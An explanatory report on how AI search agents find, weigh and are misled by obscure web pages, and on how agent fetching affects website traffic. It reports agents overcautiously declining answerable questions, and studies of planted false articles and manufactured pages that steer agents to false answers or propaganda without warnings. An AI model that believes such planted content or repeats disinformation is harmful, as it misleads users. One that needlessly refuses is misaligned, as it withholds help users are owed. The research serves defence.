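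One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. One false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and called $2.5 million a common mistake. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article, and gave the wrong figure with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still chose $8.7 million.

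People using the same search tool did much better. On a sample of 50 questions, they answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from only one of the four webs, but the results show that the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so they can't separate the damage caused by rank from the damage caused by the article's persuasive text. Xiao and Yu's experiments suggest that position alone still sways many newer models. The models tested in the artificial webs are now old, so current agents may not collapse to the same degree as GPT-5 did.

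### Do agents notice a bad source?

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested whether agents react to pages that look untrustworthy. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, which let them separately control whether the document looked credible, was relevant, and was true. They tested 12 systems. Six used OpenAI's small GPT-5 models in different settings, and the rest were built on open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

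The untrustworthy documents were easy to recognize because they had web addresses from a list of fake and misleading sites and were full of clickbait, although their facts were correct. Several of the open agents ignored these signs. Search-R1, for example, answered 78–80% of questions correctly however disreputable the sources looked. This did no harm here because the documents were true, but an agent that ignores such obvious signs is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

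The GPT-5 models were more careful. When every source looked untrustworthy, GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting declined to answer 22.5% of the time, up from 14.0%. At its highest setting, it tended to keep searching instead, and it used up all 100 searches on 62.7% of questions, up from 32.0%. The GPT-5 models also searched for a particular source or website more often. All 12 systems still gave definite answers in many cases.

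Agents found it harder to reject false documents on the right subject than irrelevant ones. One small agent, SpiqaDR, declined to answer 38.0% of the time when every document was irrelevant but only 15.2% when every document was false. Another, DR-Tulu, gave wrong answers 33.8% of the time with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones. A filter that checks only whether a page fits the question would therefore let through the false documents, which are more dangerous than the irrelevant ones.

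A model's memory gave some protection against false documents on familiar subjects. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at its medium setting still answered 60% of a set of Wikipedia-based questions correctly, compared with 66% without searching. On harder questions that it couldn't answer from memory, all the systems scored close to zero. Models can't answer most long-tail questions from memory either, so agents that have to search for those answers have the least protection.

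The real web is messier than this test, which returned one document at a time. Some of the false documents were also absurd, such as one that called Debussy a Baroque composer. More plausible errors would probably have fooled the agents more often.

### Pages made for machines

Some publishers generate pages on every subject they can, without pushing any particular falsehood. These are manufactured pages, made chiefly so that search engines or AI systems will retrieve them. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) describes a clear example. On 2 September 2026, Trellner Research asked two Perplexity models for the best products in 380 software categories and recorded all 7,534 citations.

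Three sites, WifiTalents, WorldMetrics and Gitnux, had together published 215,128 guides to the best software in various categories, far more than there are categories of software. Two of the sites titled their home pages "Facts & Grounding Page". Few human shoppers would know the technical term "grounding", which means supplying a model with documents to base its answer on.

The three sites received only 2.4% of the citations despite their enormous output, but they appeared in answers for 41 of the 380 categories. The marketing blog of one company, Guideflow, received more citations than all three. Guideflow sells interactive product demonstrations, and it got 194 citations across 96 categories, although it sells nothing in any of them. Its blog made it the third most-cited site, ahead of the research firm Gartner.

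Trellner Research infers that one operation runs all three sites, because they share a page template, a domain registrar and network settings. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof. The count also covers only Perplexity, on one day and for one kind of shopping question, where many publishers have a commercial reason to produce recommendations. It doesn't show that the recommended products were bad.

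The audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos covered more services and subjects, so it is a better guide to how common machine-written sources are. It classified 9.4% of Perplexity's readable sources as AI-generated, several times the share of citations that went to the three software sites. But the two figures measure different things, because a person can write a page purely to attract AI systems, and a scientist can use AI to write up a real experiment.

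The audit also suggests that blocking a few large page factories would remove only a small part of the AI-generated material. About 28% of the domains it could check had at least one cited page that the detector classified as AI-generated, and two thirds of those domains had exactly one. The domains with flagged pages included the US government's archive of medical papers.

### Depth, scarcity or rank?

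The evidence suggests that fringe pages reach answers mainly when few other pages cover the topic or when they rank high, rather than because agents look deep into the results. Pravda sites appeared only for narrow questions. A single false article misled agents when it was at the top of the first list of results. In the planted-page experiment, pages on the least visible sites never appeared.

Manufactured pages also come from sites more popular than most. Gitnux ranked about 43,000th on the Tranco list of popular sites, and the other two ranked close to 105,000th. Those ranks are well down the list, but millions of less popular sites have no rank.

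A page with few competitors often ranks high. Suppose a fringe page about knotweed ranks 5,000th for a broad query and first for a query containing a term that its author invented. An agent that reads five results and an agent that reads a hundred will both miss the page with the broad query and find it with the other. Reading a hundred results instead of five makes a difference only if the page ranks between sixth and hundredth, where the agent would normally retrieve better pages along with it.

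None of these experiments varied how far down the list an agent read, so they don't show that reading further is harmless. Extra results add ordinary noise, some of which will be fringe content.

The narrow queries that agents use to reach the long tail may be a greater danger. If an agent picks up an unusual term from a fringe page and searches for it, the results may consist mostly of pages by the same people. Guerra and colleagues have some indirect evidence. When they added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the share of responses containing planted material rose from 31% to 39%. But the researchers supplied those phrases, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents' own searches lead them to such results.

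Search engines kept out the 15 least visible planted pages because they were obscure, not because they were false. A hobbyist who publishes careful measurements on a new website without submitting it to a search engine faces the same barrier.

### Warnings, corroboration and declining to answer

Warnings are the mildest defence, and AI systems often omit them or word them badly. Of the 30 responses that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented the site's claims as one side of "conflicting reports", as if the propaganda network were an ordinary news outlet. Google shows warning banners for some data voids. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should pass these banners on to chatbots, but say they appear inconsistently even in ordinary search.

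A specific warning would probably be more useful than a general reminder that AI can make mistakes, which people soon learn to ignore. An agent has access to its search results, so it could tell the parent that the only page it found about the supplement belongs to the company selling it. The parent would then have much of the information that a results page shows.

Checking whether other sources agree works well when good pages exist. In the artificial webs, several independent articles supported the true answer and usually only one supported the false answer, so an agent that compared them properly would have been right. In a data void, the agent has no good pages to check a claim against. Agreement between sources can also mislead if one publisher runs several sites. An agent that counted WifiTalents, WorldMetrics and Gitnux as three independent reviewers could become more confident without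 any new evidence.

*DeepStress* made checking documents against one another easier than it would be in practice. In one condition, about half of the documents were false, but their errors were unrelated, so only the true documents consistently agreed. A real campaign repeats the same false claim on many sites.

Requiring two independent sources would also exclude many of the pages that make the long tail worth searching. For example, a county geologist's well records may be the only record of those wells. Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that telling disinformation from a niche or minority view may ultimately take human judgement.

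Declining to answer is safest when the only evidence is bad, but a cautious agent will also decline some questions when the evidence is good. GPT-5-mini at its lowest setting declined 14.0% of questions even when every document was credible, relevant and true. Instead of answering confidently or declining, an agent can often report what it found and where. For the well records, it could give the water depth and say that the figure comes from one geologist's survey. For the supplement, it could say that it found no independent information and so can't call the product safe.

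Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines work with reputable news organisations to cover neglected subjects before unreliable pages do. This could work for predictable topics, such as an approaching election, but not for terms that propagandists invent, because nobody can write about those in advance.

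## When to stop searching and how to weigh what was found

Reading takes an agent little effort, but it still has to decide when to stop and how much each page should change its conclusion. Economists and philosophers studied both decisions decades before AI agents existed. Search strategies range from satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough, to exhaustive search, which means trying to find every relevant item before judging.

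### Good enough

Satisficing began as a criticism of economics, whose textbooks described a person who knows every option, can put a value on every outcome, and picks the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do, or could do, these calculations. Someone selling a house, for instance, may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. In Simon's account, the seller sets an acceptable price, such as $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it.

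The acceptable level, which psychologists call the aspiration level, changes with experience. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who starts with a high price and gets no suitable offers gradually lowers it, without calculating a probability.

This can save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar shortcut on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ sequences, and the shortcut left fewer than 100 to examine.

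Lowering the aspiration level over time suits house sales better than factual questions. A seller needs a buyer in the end, so a lower price is better than no sale. But an agent that lowers its standards in a data void will eventually accept the manufacturer's page about an invented supplement.

### When the next source isn't worth opening

Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961) treats searching as something people buy. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted prices from $2,350 to $2,515 for the same model of Chevrolet, so a buyer could save money by visiting more than one. Stigler's rule is to keep searching until another search would cost as much as it is expected to save.

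In Stigler's simplest example, half of the sellers charge $2 and half charge $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. With two visits, the lowest price found averages $2.25, and with three it averages about $2.13. Each further visit saves half as much as the one before.

If a visit costs ten cents, the buyer should make three, because a fourth would save only about six cents. If a visit costs one cent, the buyer should make six, so a tenfold drop in price only doubles the number of visits worth making. Agents' returns from extra searches diminish in the same general pattern.

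Fixing the number of visits in advance is wasteful, since a buyer who finds the $2 price at the first shop has no reason to visit another. Setting one retrieval depth for every query is wasteful in a similar way. Stigler also noticed that buyers in an unfamiliar market don't know how much prices vary, so they can't tell how long to search. Similarly, a homeowner who finds five similar pages about knotweed can't tell whether the experts agree or the search has covered only part of the subject.

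In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had "poured the search theory back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". To follow Stigler's rule, a searcher must estimate the costs and benefits of searching further, which may be as hard as the original decision. But Simon conceded that an aspiration level that adapts to experience might, in the long run, lead to the same choices.

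Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, let the sources differ and let the searcher decide again after each one. In Weitzman's version, Pandora has a row of closed boxes. Each costs something to open and holds an unknown prize, and she keeps only the best prize she finds. Every box gets a number z, the solution of

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of opening the box, X is the value of the prize, and E is the average over everything the box might hold. If the best find so far is worth exactly z, the expected improvement from opening this box equals c. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest z, and stop once her best find is worth more than the z of every closed box.

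Suppose a source is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The equation becomes c = 0.2 × (10 − z). When c is 1, z is 5, so a searcher who already has something worth 6 should not open the source. When c is 0.1, z is 9.5 and the same searcher should open it, so a longer search is justified when reading takes fewer resources.

Reading effort affects z most for unpromising sources. In the earlier example of a hundred knotweed results, half of the first ten were useful but only a tenth of the rest. If a useful page is worth 10 and the effort of reading a page is 1 on the same scale, z is 8 for each of the first ten pages and 0 for the others, so a person who has found anything of value has no reason to look past tenth place. If the effort is 0.1, z is 9.8 for the first ten and 9 for the rest, so an agent whose best page is worth less than 9 should keep reading.

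### Opening the long shot first

Weitzman's rule can rank a long shot above a safe choice, even when the safe choice is worth more on its own. In one example, a company can develop one or both of two new production methods but will use only one. The safe method costs 15 to develop and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. The risky one costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At Weitzman's interest rate, the safe method is worth 55.5 on its own and the risky one only 19.7.

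The company should still develop the risky method first, because that plan is worth 56.3 and starting with the safe method is worth 55.9. If the risky method succeeds, the company saves the cost of developing the safe one, and if it fails, the safe one is still available. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case by pointing out that the searcher learns more about what to do next from opening the riskier box first.

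By the same logic, an agent should sometimes open an obscure thesis before a dependable overview, because it can always go back to the overview.

Weitzman listed many of the rule's limits. The rule doesn't cover opening several boxes at once, or learning from one box what another is likely to hold. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that a rule of the same form is still optimal for many kinds of learning. But a research agent usually combines several sources instead of keeping only the best, and the rule wasn't designed for that.

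False pages are a more serious problem. Pandora can see what each prize is worth, so a bad box costs her only the fee for opening it. That is why z does not depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. But an agent may believe a false page and give a worse answer than if it had never read the page.

Suppose the source in the first example also has a 10% chance of misleading the agent, at a loss of 10. Counting the expected loss of 1 as part of the cost raises the cost from 0.1 to 1.1 and lowers z from 9.5 to 4.5. This is slightly below the z of 5 for a safe source with ten times the reading cost. An agent that is easily misled therefore gains little from a low reading cost.

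### How much the search missed

All of these rules assume that searchers have some idea of what they haven't found. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a study in which two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit searched almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned these into keyword queries and revised the queries until the lawyers stated in writing that they were satisfied.

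The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request and believed they had them, but they had about 20%. The share exceeded 75% for only one of the 40 requests Blair and Maron scored, and the lowest was 2.8%.

To estimate what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the samples came from outside their own results. Because the sampling covered only those parts, the share of relevant documents found may have been even lower than 20%.

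The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because about 79% of the documents they received were relevant and they could not see what the searches had missed. Blair and Maron blamed the misses on the need to guess the exact words that useful documents would contain. Having paralegals enter the searches was not the main problem. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches themselves, they found 15% of the relevant documents on average, compared with the paralegals' 11%, and the difference could easily have been chance.

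Many modern search engines match meaning as well as words, so the 20% is a poor guide to how much agents miss. The overconfidence is more likely to apply to agents, because they also see only what they have retrieved. A list of forty relevant pages looks the same whether the total is fifty or five hundred.

Searchers can roughly estimate how many relevant pages exist with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 40 relevant pages, a separate search finds 30, and 12 pages appear in both. The second search found 12 of the first search's 40 pages, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all relevant pages, there are about 100, and the two searches together have found 58 of them.

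This works only if the searches are independent. Two searches by the same model would probably miss many of the same pages. Their results would then overlap more than those of independent searches, and the estimate would be too low. Using different search engines or languages should help.

Finding every source is also less valuable if the missing ones are poor. A 2003 study by Matthias Egger and colleagues compared easy-to-find clinical trials with trials that were unpublished, in languages other than English, or missing from the main databases. The hard-to-find trials tended to be smaller and of lower quality. Unpublished trials tended to show smaller treatment benefits than published ones, while non-English and unindexed trials tended to show larger benefits. Egger and colleagues advised reviewers with limited resources to prioritize checking quality carefully over searching more extensively.

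Medicine is unusual because its journals and databases already filter trials to some extent. Local history has no comparable filter, so a source's obscurity is weaker evidence about its quality. But in both fields, an agent with a fixed budget must choose between opening ten more pages and checking the methods of the ones it has already found.

### Why free evidence should help

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea back to Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, and others. In a 1931 paper, Hosiasson imagined a card lying face down. A card from an ordinary pack has a 3/13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). But this card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Both probabilities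 are correct given the information they use, so Hosiasson asked why people prefer the one based on more information.

Good's answer was that more evidence leads to better choices. Suppose a homeowner has to choose between two knotweed treatments, exactly one of which will work. Treatment A has a 60% chance of working and B has a 40% chance, and success is worth 10. Without more evidence, the homeowner should choose A, which has an expected value of 6.

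Now the homeowner can read a free report that names the right treatment 80% of the time. The table shows how much each combination of choice and report contributes to the expected value.

| | Report names A | Report names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Choose B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

Without the report, the homeowner has to pick one row and can get 6 at most. With the report, the homeowner can pick the better number in each column, for a total of 8. In general, if f(j, k) is the number for choice j and report k, then

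Σ max f(j, k) ≥ max Σ f(j, k)

The left side adds up the results when the homeowner makes the best choice for each report, while the right side is the result of making a single choice for all reports. The left side can't be smaller, because the homeowner can make the same choice for every report. If the report were right only 55% of the time, the homeowner should choose A whatever it said, and both sides would be 6.

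A related principle, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence, concerns evidence people already have. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, states it as a duty to base one's degrees of belief on all of one's evidence, and also justifies it with Good's proof. Good argued that consulting what one already knows is a kind of observation, so his theorem also applies to it if it takes negligible time and effort.

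Under the principle of total evidence, an agent that has read forty pages must weigh all of them, not just the three that agree with its first guess. The principle doesn't require the agent to keep searching or to cite every page it read.

### When more evidence makes a belief worse

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind its proof. The three that matter most for web search are that the evidence is free, that the reader interprets it correctly, and that the reader allows for how it was selected.

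Extra pages use an agent's computation and distract it, and they take up a person's attention. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that the norms of inquiry can conflict with the traditional norms for belief, which allow people to believe whatever their evidence supports. For example, someone counting the windows of the Chrysler Building has to ignore many other things they could learn by looking around, because attending to those would interrupt the count. An agent checking whether the law allows stem injection beside a stream has a similar reason to skip an accurate history of knotweed.

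Correct interpretation is the hardest assumption to meet. Good's theorem calculates expected value from the reader's own beliefs, including beliefs about how reliable the evidence is. If the homeowner trusts the report to be right 80% of the time but it is actually right 30% of the time, following it is worth 3, half as much as ignoring it. Reading the report does harm here whenever it is right less than 60% of the time. The single false article that eliminated most of GPT-5's correct answers did this kind of harm.

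An interested party can mislead readers using only true evidence. Suppose a weedkiller company runs ten small trials and publishes three favourable ones. A useful product has a 60% chance of a favourable result in each trial, and a useless one has a 30% chance. A reader who thinks these were the only three trials will double the odds that the product works for each result, multiplying them by 8 in total.

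A reader should be much less impressed after learning about the other seven trials and that the company would publish three favourable results if it had them. The chance of getting at least three favourable results out of ten is 99% for a useful product and 62% for a useless one, so the odds that the product is useful should rise by a factor of only 1.6. The published trials are still worth reading, as Good's theorem implies, but only for someone who knows how the company chose them.

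Search engines also select evidence. Thomas Simpson's *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012) compares a search engine to a stand-in for an expert, because it points people towards sources as a knowledgeable friend might. Simpson proposes judging search engines by how quickly they lead people to relevant pages, whether they put authoritative sources first, and whether their results are objective. Personalised results threaten objectivity because they depend on who is asking. An agent makes a third selection, after the publisher's and the search engine's, when it decides which pages to open and when to stop searching.

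### How order and stopping bias the evidence

In *Search Shapes Conclusions* (September 2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues measured how far the documents an agent reads differ from those it could have read. They scored every document in a fixed collection from −1 to 1, according to which side of the question it supported and how strongly. They then compared the average score of the documents the agent opened with the average for the whole collection, which was the target.

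The order of search results made a large difference to what an agent read. In one test, a public research agent searched documents about 36 debatable claims, starting from the same query twice for each claim, once with supporting documents ranked first and once with opposing documents ranked first. After two selections, the average score of the documents read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, more than a quarter of the scale. By the fourth round, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs of runs, so the early documents had also changed what the agent searched for.

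The researchers' correction, called CESS, begins by predicting every document's score before the search. It then adjusts the average prediction using the documents the agent opened:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

K is the maximum number of rounds, and N is the number of documents. For each document the agent opened, p is the probability that the agent would choose it, and s is the probability that the search would last long enough to open it. Dividing by p and s gives more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to reach, because they represent similar documents it missed.

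Suppose five studies support a treatment, with scores of 1, and five oppose it, with scores of −1. The average across all ten is 0. The agent opens one study, with an 18% chance of choosing each supporting study and a 2% chance of choosing each opposing one. The expected score of the study it reads is therefore 0.8.

If every prediction is 0, the correction gives 1/(10 × 0.18) = 0.56 for a supporting study and −1/(10 × 0.02) = −5 for an opposing one. These average out to 0 over many searches, but any single estimate is far off, and −5 is outside the scale of −1 to 1. CESS therefore limits estimates to that range and moves them towards a steadier figure, usually the average prediction.

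The results were mixed. In the table, a direction is wrong if it puts a claim in a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the one based on the full collection.

| Test | Average error, documents read | Average error, CESS | Wrong direction, documents read | Wrong direction, CESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 medical questions, four rounds | 0.17 | 0.16 | Not reported | Not reported |
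| 36 claims, public agent, two selections | 0.57 | 0.23 | 49% | 31% |
| 36 claims, up to five rounds | 0.47 | 0.43 | 42% | 42% |
| 36 claims, up to ten rounds | 0.41 | 0.31 | 42% | 52% |

CESS reduced the average error in every test, but in the longest searches it got the direction wrong more often than a plain average of the documents read. It was also less sensitive to order in all four tests. On the medical questions, for example, reversing the order changed the plain average by 0.24 and the CESS estimate by 0.15.

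Much of the benefit came from predicting scores in advance. With the public agent, the predictions alone had an average error of 0.24, almost as low as CESS's 0.23. In the ten-round test, moving the plain average most of the way towards a typical answer from other questions gave an error of 0.24, lower than CESS's 0.31. But on the medical questions, the predictions alone did much worse than reading.

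The evidence on stopping is weaker. In another 4,800 searches, the researchers compared agents that chose their own documents and stopping points with searches that picked documents at random or always ran for ten rounds. Agents that could stop early stopped after about five rounds on average. When the researchers repeated the searches, the effect of the agents' document choices was fairly consistent, scoring about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The effect of early stopping scored only about 0.10, so this experiment provides little evidence about which questions early stopping distorts.

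CESS also can't show how much the search order influenced an agent. If the correction works, searches in opposite orders give the same estimate even if the agent read completely different documents. Measuring that influence requires running the search in both orders. A user could try a rough version by asking an agent to search for evidence against a claim first, then repeating the question with the evidence for it first.

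The method would be hard to use on the open web, where nobody has a complete list of documents or knows the chance that an agent will open each one. If the agent has no chance of reaching some documents, CESS gives a range instead of a single figure. In one simulation, the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, which leaves a range covering about 96% of the scale.

Even a perfect correction would recover only the average opinion in the collection, which may be wrong. Each document counts equally by default, so ten reprints of a press release outweigh one field trial. Xiao and colleagues note that the method can give duplicates less weight, but someone has to identify them first.

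### Three pages or one source

Counting the pages that support a claim is misleading because their evidence adds up only if they are independent. Suppose a treatment is as likely to work as not, and each independent page supporting it doubles the odds that it works. Three such pages raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If two of the three were copied from the other, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, and more copies don't raise them.

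An agent often can't tell whether one page copied another, and a 50% chance of copying can remove most of the second page's value as evidence. Suppose a page supports a claim 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, so its support doubles the odds that the claim is true. A second page also supports the claim, but there is a 50% chance that its author copied the first. Given the first page's support, the second page's support was 90% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.29. Together, the two pages multiply the odds by about 2.6, instead of the 4 they would if they were independent.

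An agent doesn't need exact figures to reason this way. Good argued that people can also improve a set of beliefs by combining judgements of probability with rough comparisons, such as judging one piece of evidence stronger than another.

Pages on different websites, with different authors and wording, may still not be independent. Two journalists may have interviewed the same scientist, two scientists may have used the same data, and two pages may have come from the same language model. A shared mistake is one of the best signs of copying. If five gardening sites all give the same wrong year for a knotweed trial, they almost certainly got it from one another or from a common source.

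Copying a conclusion, like linking to it, can add evidence if the person doing it checks the source first. For example, a botanist who checks a trial's data before repeating its conclusion adds evidence, even if the botanist's page uses the same words.

### How much weight a minority view deserves

An agent that discounts copies still has to decide how to weigh the views when most competent sources hold one and a few hold another. Wikipedia's policy on due weight gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable published sources. Support among the general public doesn't count, and an article on a mainstream subject can leave out a view that hardly anyone holds.

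This rule is about how to describe the state of opinion, and the share of space a view gets is not the probability that it is true. In 1984, a specialist might reasonably have put the odds that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers at 1 to 50. Evidence ten times as likely if the theory was true as if it was false would have raised the odds to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. Equally strong evidence from an independent team would have raised the odds to 2 to 1, while most textbooks still gave the old explanation.

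A good answer at the 17% stage would have given the standard explanation first and then said that one team had serious evidence for a different one. Omitting the second explanation would have hidden something a patient might want to ask a doctor about, and presenting the two as equals would have misled the patient about what most specialists thought.

The strength of a consensus also depends on whether its members reached it independently. If two hundred specialists each examined the evidence, their agreement is very strong support for a claim, but if they all learned the claim from one textbook, their agreement adds little to the textbook. One sign an agent can check is whether the review articles cite experiments or only each other.

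A minority view can also be worth reading even if it is probably wrong. Weitzman's rule favours opening such a source when it would matter greatly if right and is easy to check. Marshall and Warren's papers linking a bacterium to peptic ulcers met both conditions. If they were right, antibiotics could treat ulcers, and other laboratories could look for the bacterium in their own patients.

Some web pages claim that apricot kernels cure cancer. A cure would matter greatly, so an agent may have good reason to look into the claim. But once it finds that the supporting pages come from sellers and that the kernels can cause cyanide poisoning, it should warn the user instead of presenting a debate.

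## How agents' reading changes what becomes popular

When a person opens the knotweed field trial from a list of search results, the search engine records a click, which can raise the page's ranking, and the site earns a little money from advertisements. The reader may also come back later, subscribe, or link to the trial. An agent can read the same page for the same person without any of these effects, so a page can contribute to thousands of answers while remaining obscure and earning its site nothing.

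### What an agent's visit leaves behind

Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues built websites to test what AI services do with a page (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each page contained several codes that nobody could guess. The researchers asked a service for one code, then for another from the same page, sometimes using a different account. If the second answer was right and the website had received no new request, the service must have reused a stored copy of the page.

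OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages across accounts in every completed trial of their developer interfaces. The ChatGPT and Claude apps did the same, and Grok's app did so in two trials out of three. OpenAI fetched a page again after about 30 minutes, but Anthropic and xAI could keep answering from an old copy for a day or more.

These three companies' fetchers also showed no sign of running the scripts on a page. Most online advertisements and visitor counters are scripts, so a typical fetch earns the site no advertising money and doesn't appear in its usual audience figures. Agents that operate a real browser are an exception.

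| | A person opens the page | An agent fetches it | An agent reuses a stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the site's own log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Click on a search result | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Advertisements load | Usually | Usually not | No |
| Fee, if the site charges for each fetch | No | Yes | No |
| Chance of a link, subscription or return visit | Yes | Only if the user follows the citation | Only if the user follows the citation |

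xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser and sends about six requests per question from many different networks, so the owner of a small site who checks the log could mistake one question to Grok for six visitors.

Some sites now charge AI companies for each fetch, but stored copies limit what they can earn. Suppose a site charges one cent per fetch and a service keeps each copy for 30 minutes. A page used in 5,000 answers a day then earns at most 48 cents a day. An obscure page used in one answer a week earns far more per answer, but its one cent a week is too little to keep a field trial's results online.

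Services can store failures too. After a test page went down and came back, Anthropic's answers still described it as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours. A hobbyist's site that fails for a few minutes could be missing from answers for the rest of the day.

### Crawlers and rarely read pages

AI companies also run crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to train models or build search indexes. In mid-2025, fetches made to answer a user's request were only about a fifth of the AI bot traffic that the network company Fastly observed, according to Chen and colleagues. But such fetches increased more than 15-fold over 2025 on Cloudflare's network.

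AI crawlers can make the long tail of rarely read pages expensive to serve. Chen and colleagues cite a report by Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, that crawlers favour these pages. Wikimedia's regional data centres hold copies of pages that people often read, but requests for rarely read pages usually have to go to its main data centres.

Suppose a site has 1,000 pages and keeps regional copies of the 100 most popular, which receive 90% of people's visits. A thousand visits by people would send 100 requests to the main data centre. A crawler that reads every page once also makes 1,000 visits but sends 900 requests there, nine times as many. Agents that fetch obscure pages for users should also request pages that have no regional copy, but Wikimedia's report is about crawlers.

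*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler read 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website. Because this ratio describes a crawler, it doesn't show how often a page gains a visitor when an agent reads it for a user.

### How often people follow the citations

Few users open the pages an AI answer cites, so they replace few of the missing clicks. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. When a results page had an Overview, people clicked a source it cited on only 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no Overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

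The 1% is probably slightly too low, because the researchers reloaded the results pages in April, when some of the Overviews may have changed, and recorded at most three sources for each. Overviews may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%, because they appear more often for questions, and people may click on fewer results when they ask a question anyway. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but other differences could still contribute to it.

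In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment with 1,065 people who installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and closed the gap on the page so that almost nobody noticed. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't, a drop of 38%. On other searches, the two groups behaved alike. Both groups searched equally often, so people who saw Overviews didn't make up the lost clicks elsewhere on Google.

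In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8% and report that links inside the Overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. People who clicked through from results with Overviews stayed on the page no longer than people whose results had none, which is evidence against Google's claim that the remaining visits are of higher quality.

The first result lost the most clicks, followed by the second and third. Those clicks help a leading page stay in the lead, so Overviews should slow the loop between ranking and popularity. They don't reverse it, because a page in fourteenth place gains nothing when the page in first place loses half its visitors.

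### Which sites lose visits

Wikipedia has lost some search visitors even though AI systems cite it heavily. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used this gap to compare about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

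Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Overviews appeared for a minority of searches, so the effect on searches that showed one was probably much larger. The estimate depends on the comparison, and the fall was 16.5% when measured against Japanese articles over a shorter period.

Smaller sites may have lost far more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Nicolas Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release. For about five months, these people searched as much as before. Then their use of search engines began to fall, eventually by 21.7%.

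Padilla and colleagues also divided websites into four groups with equal total traffic, ranging from seven sites in the top group to about 4.5 million in the bottom group. The adopters' traffic to the bottom group fell by 41.8%, while their traffic to the 500 largest sites showed no significant decline. The bottom group accounted for a quarter of all traffic, yet the adopters' total browsing barely changed, which suggests that bigger sites gained traffic or that the estimate is imprecise. The chatbots of 2023 also differed greatly from today's agents.

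These losses are compatible with the finding that Overviews take clicks mainly from the top results, because a small site can rank first for a narrow query, such as the one about the accordion. If an agent uses a page that nobody was going to find, the page loses no visits. Its author gains an audience but doesn't see it and earns nothing from it.

A citation in an AI answer can also bring people to a site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments, by more people, in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit seldom ranks near the top of ordinary results but is among the sites that Overviews cite most, so it had fewer search clicks to lose and more visibility to gain.

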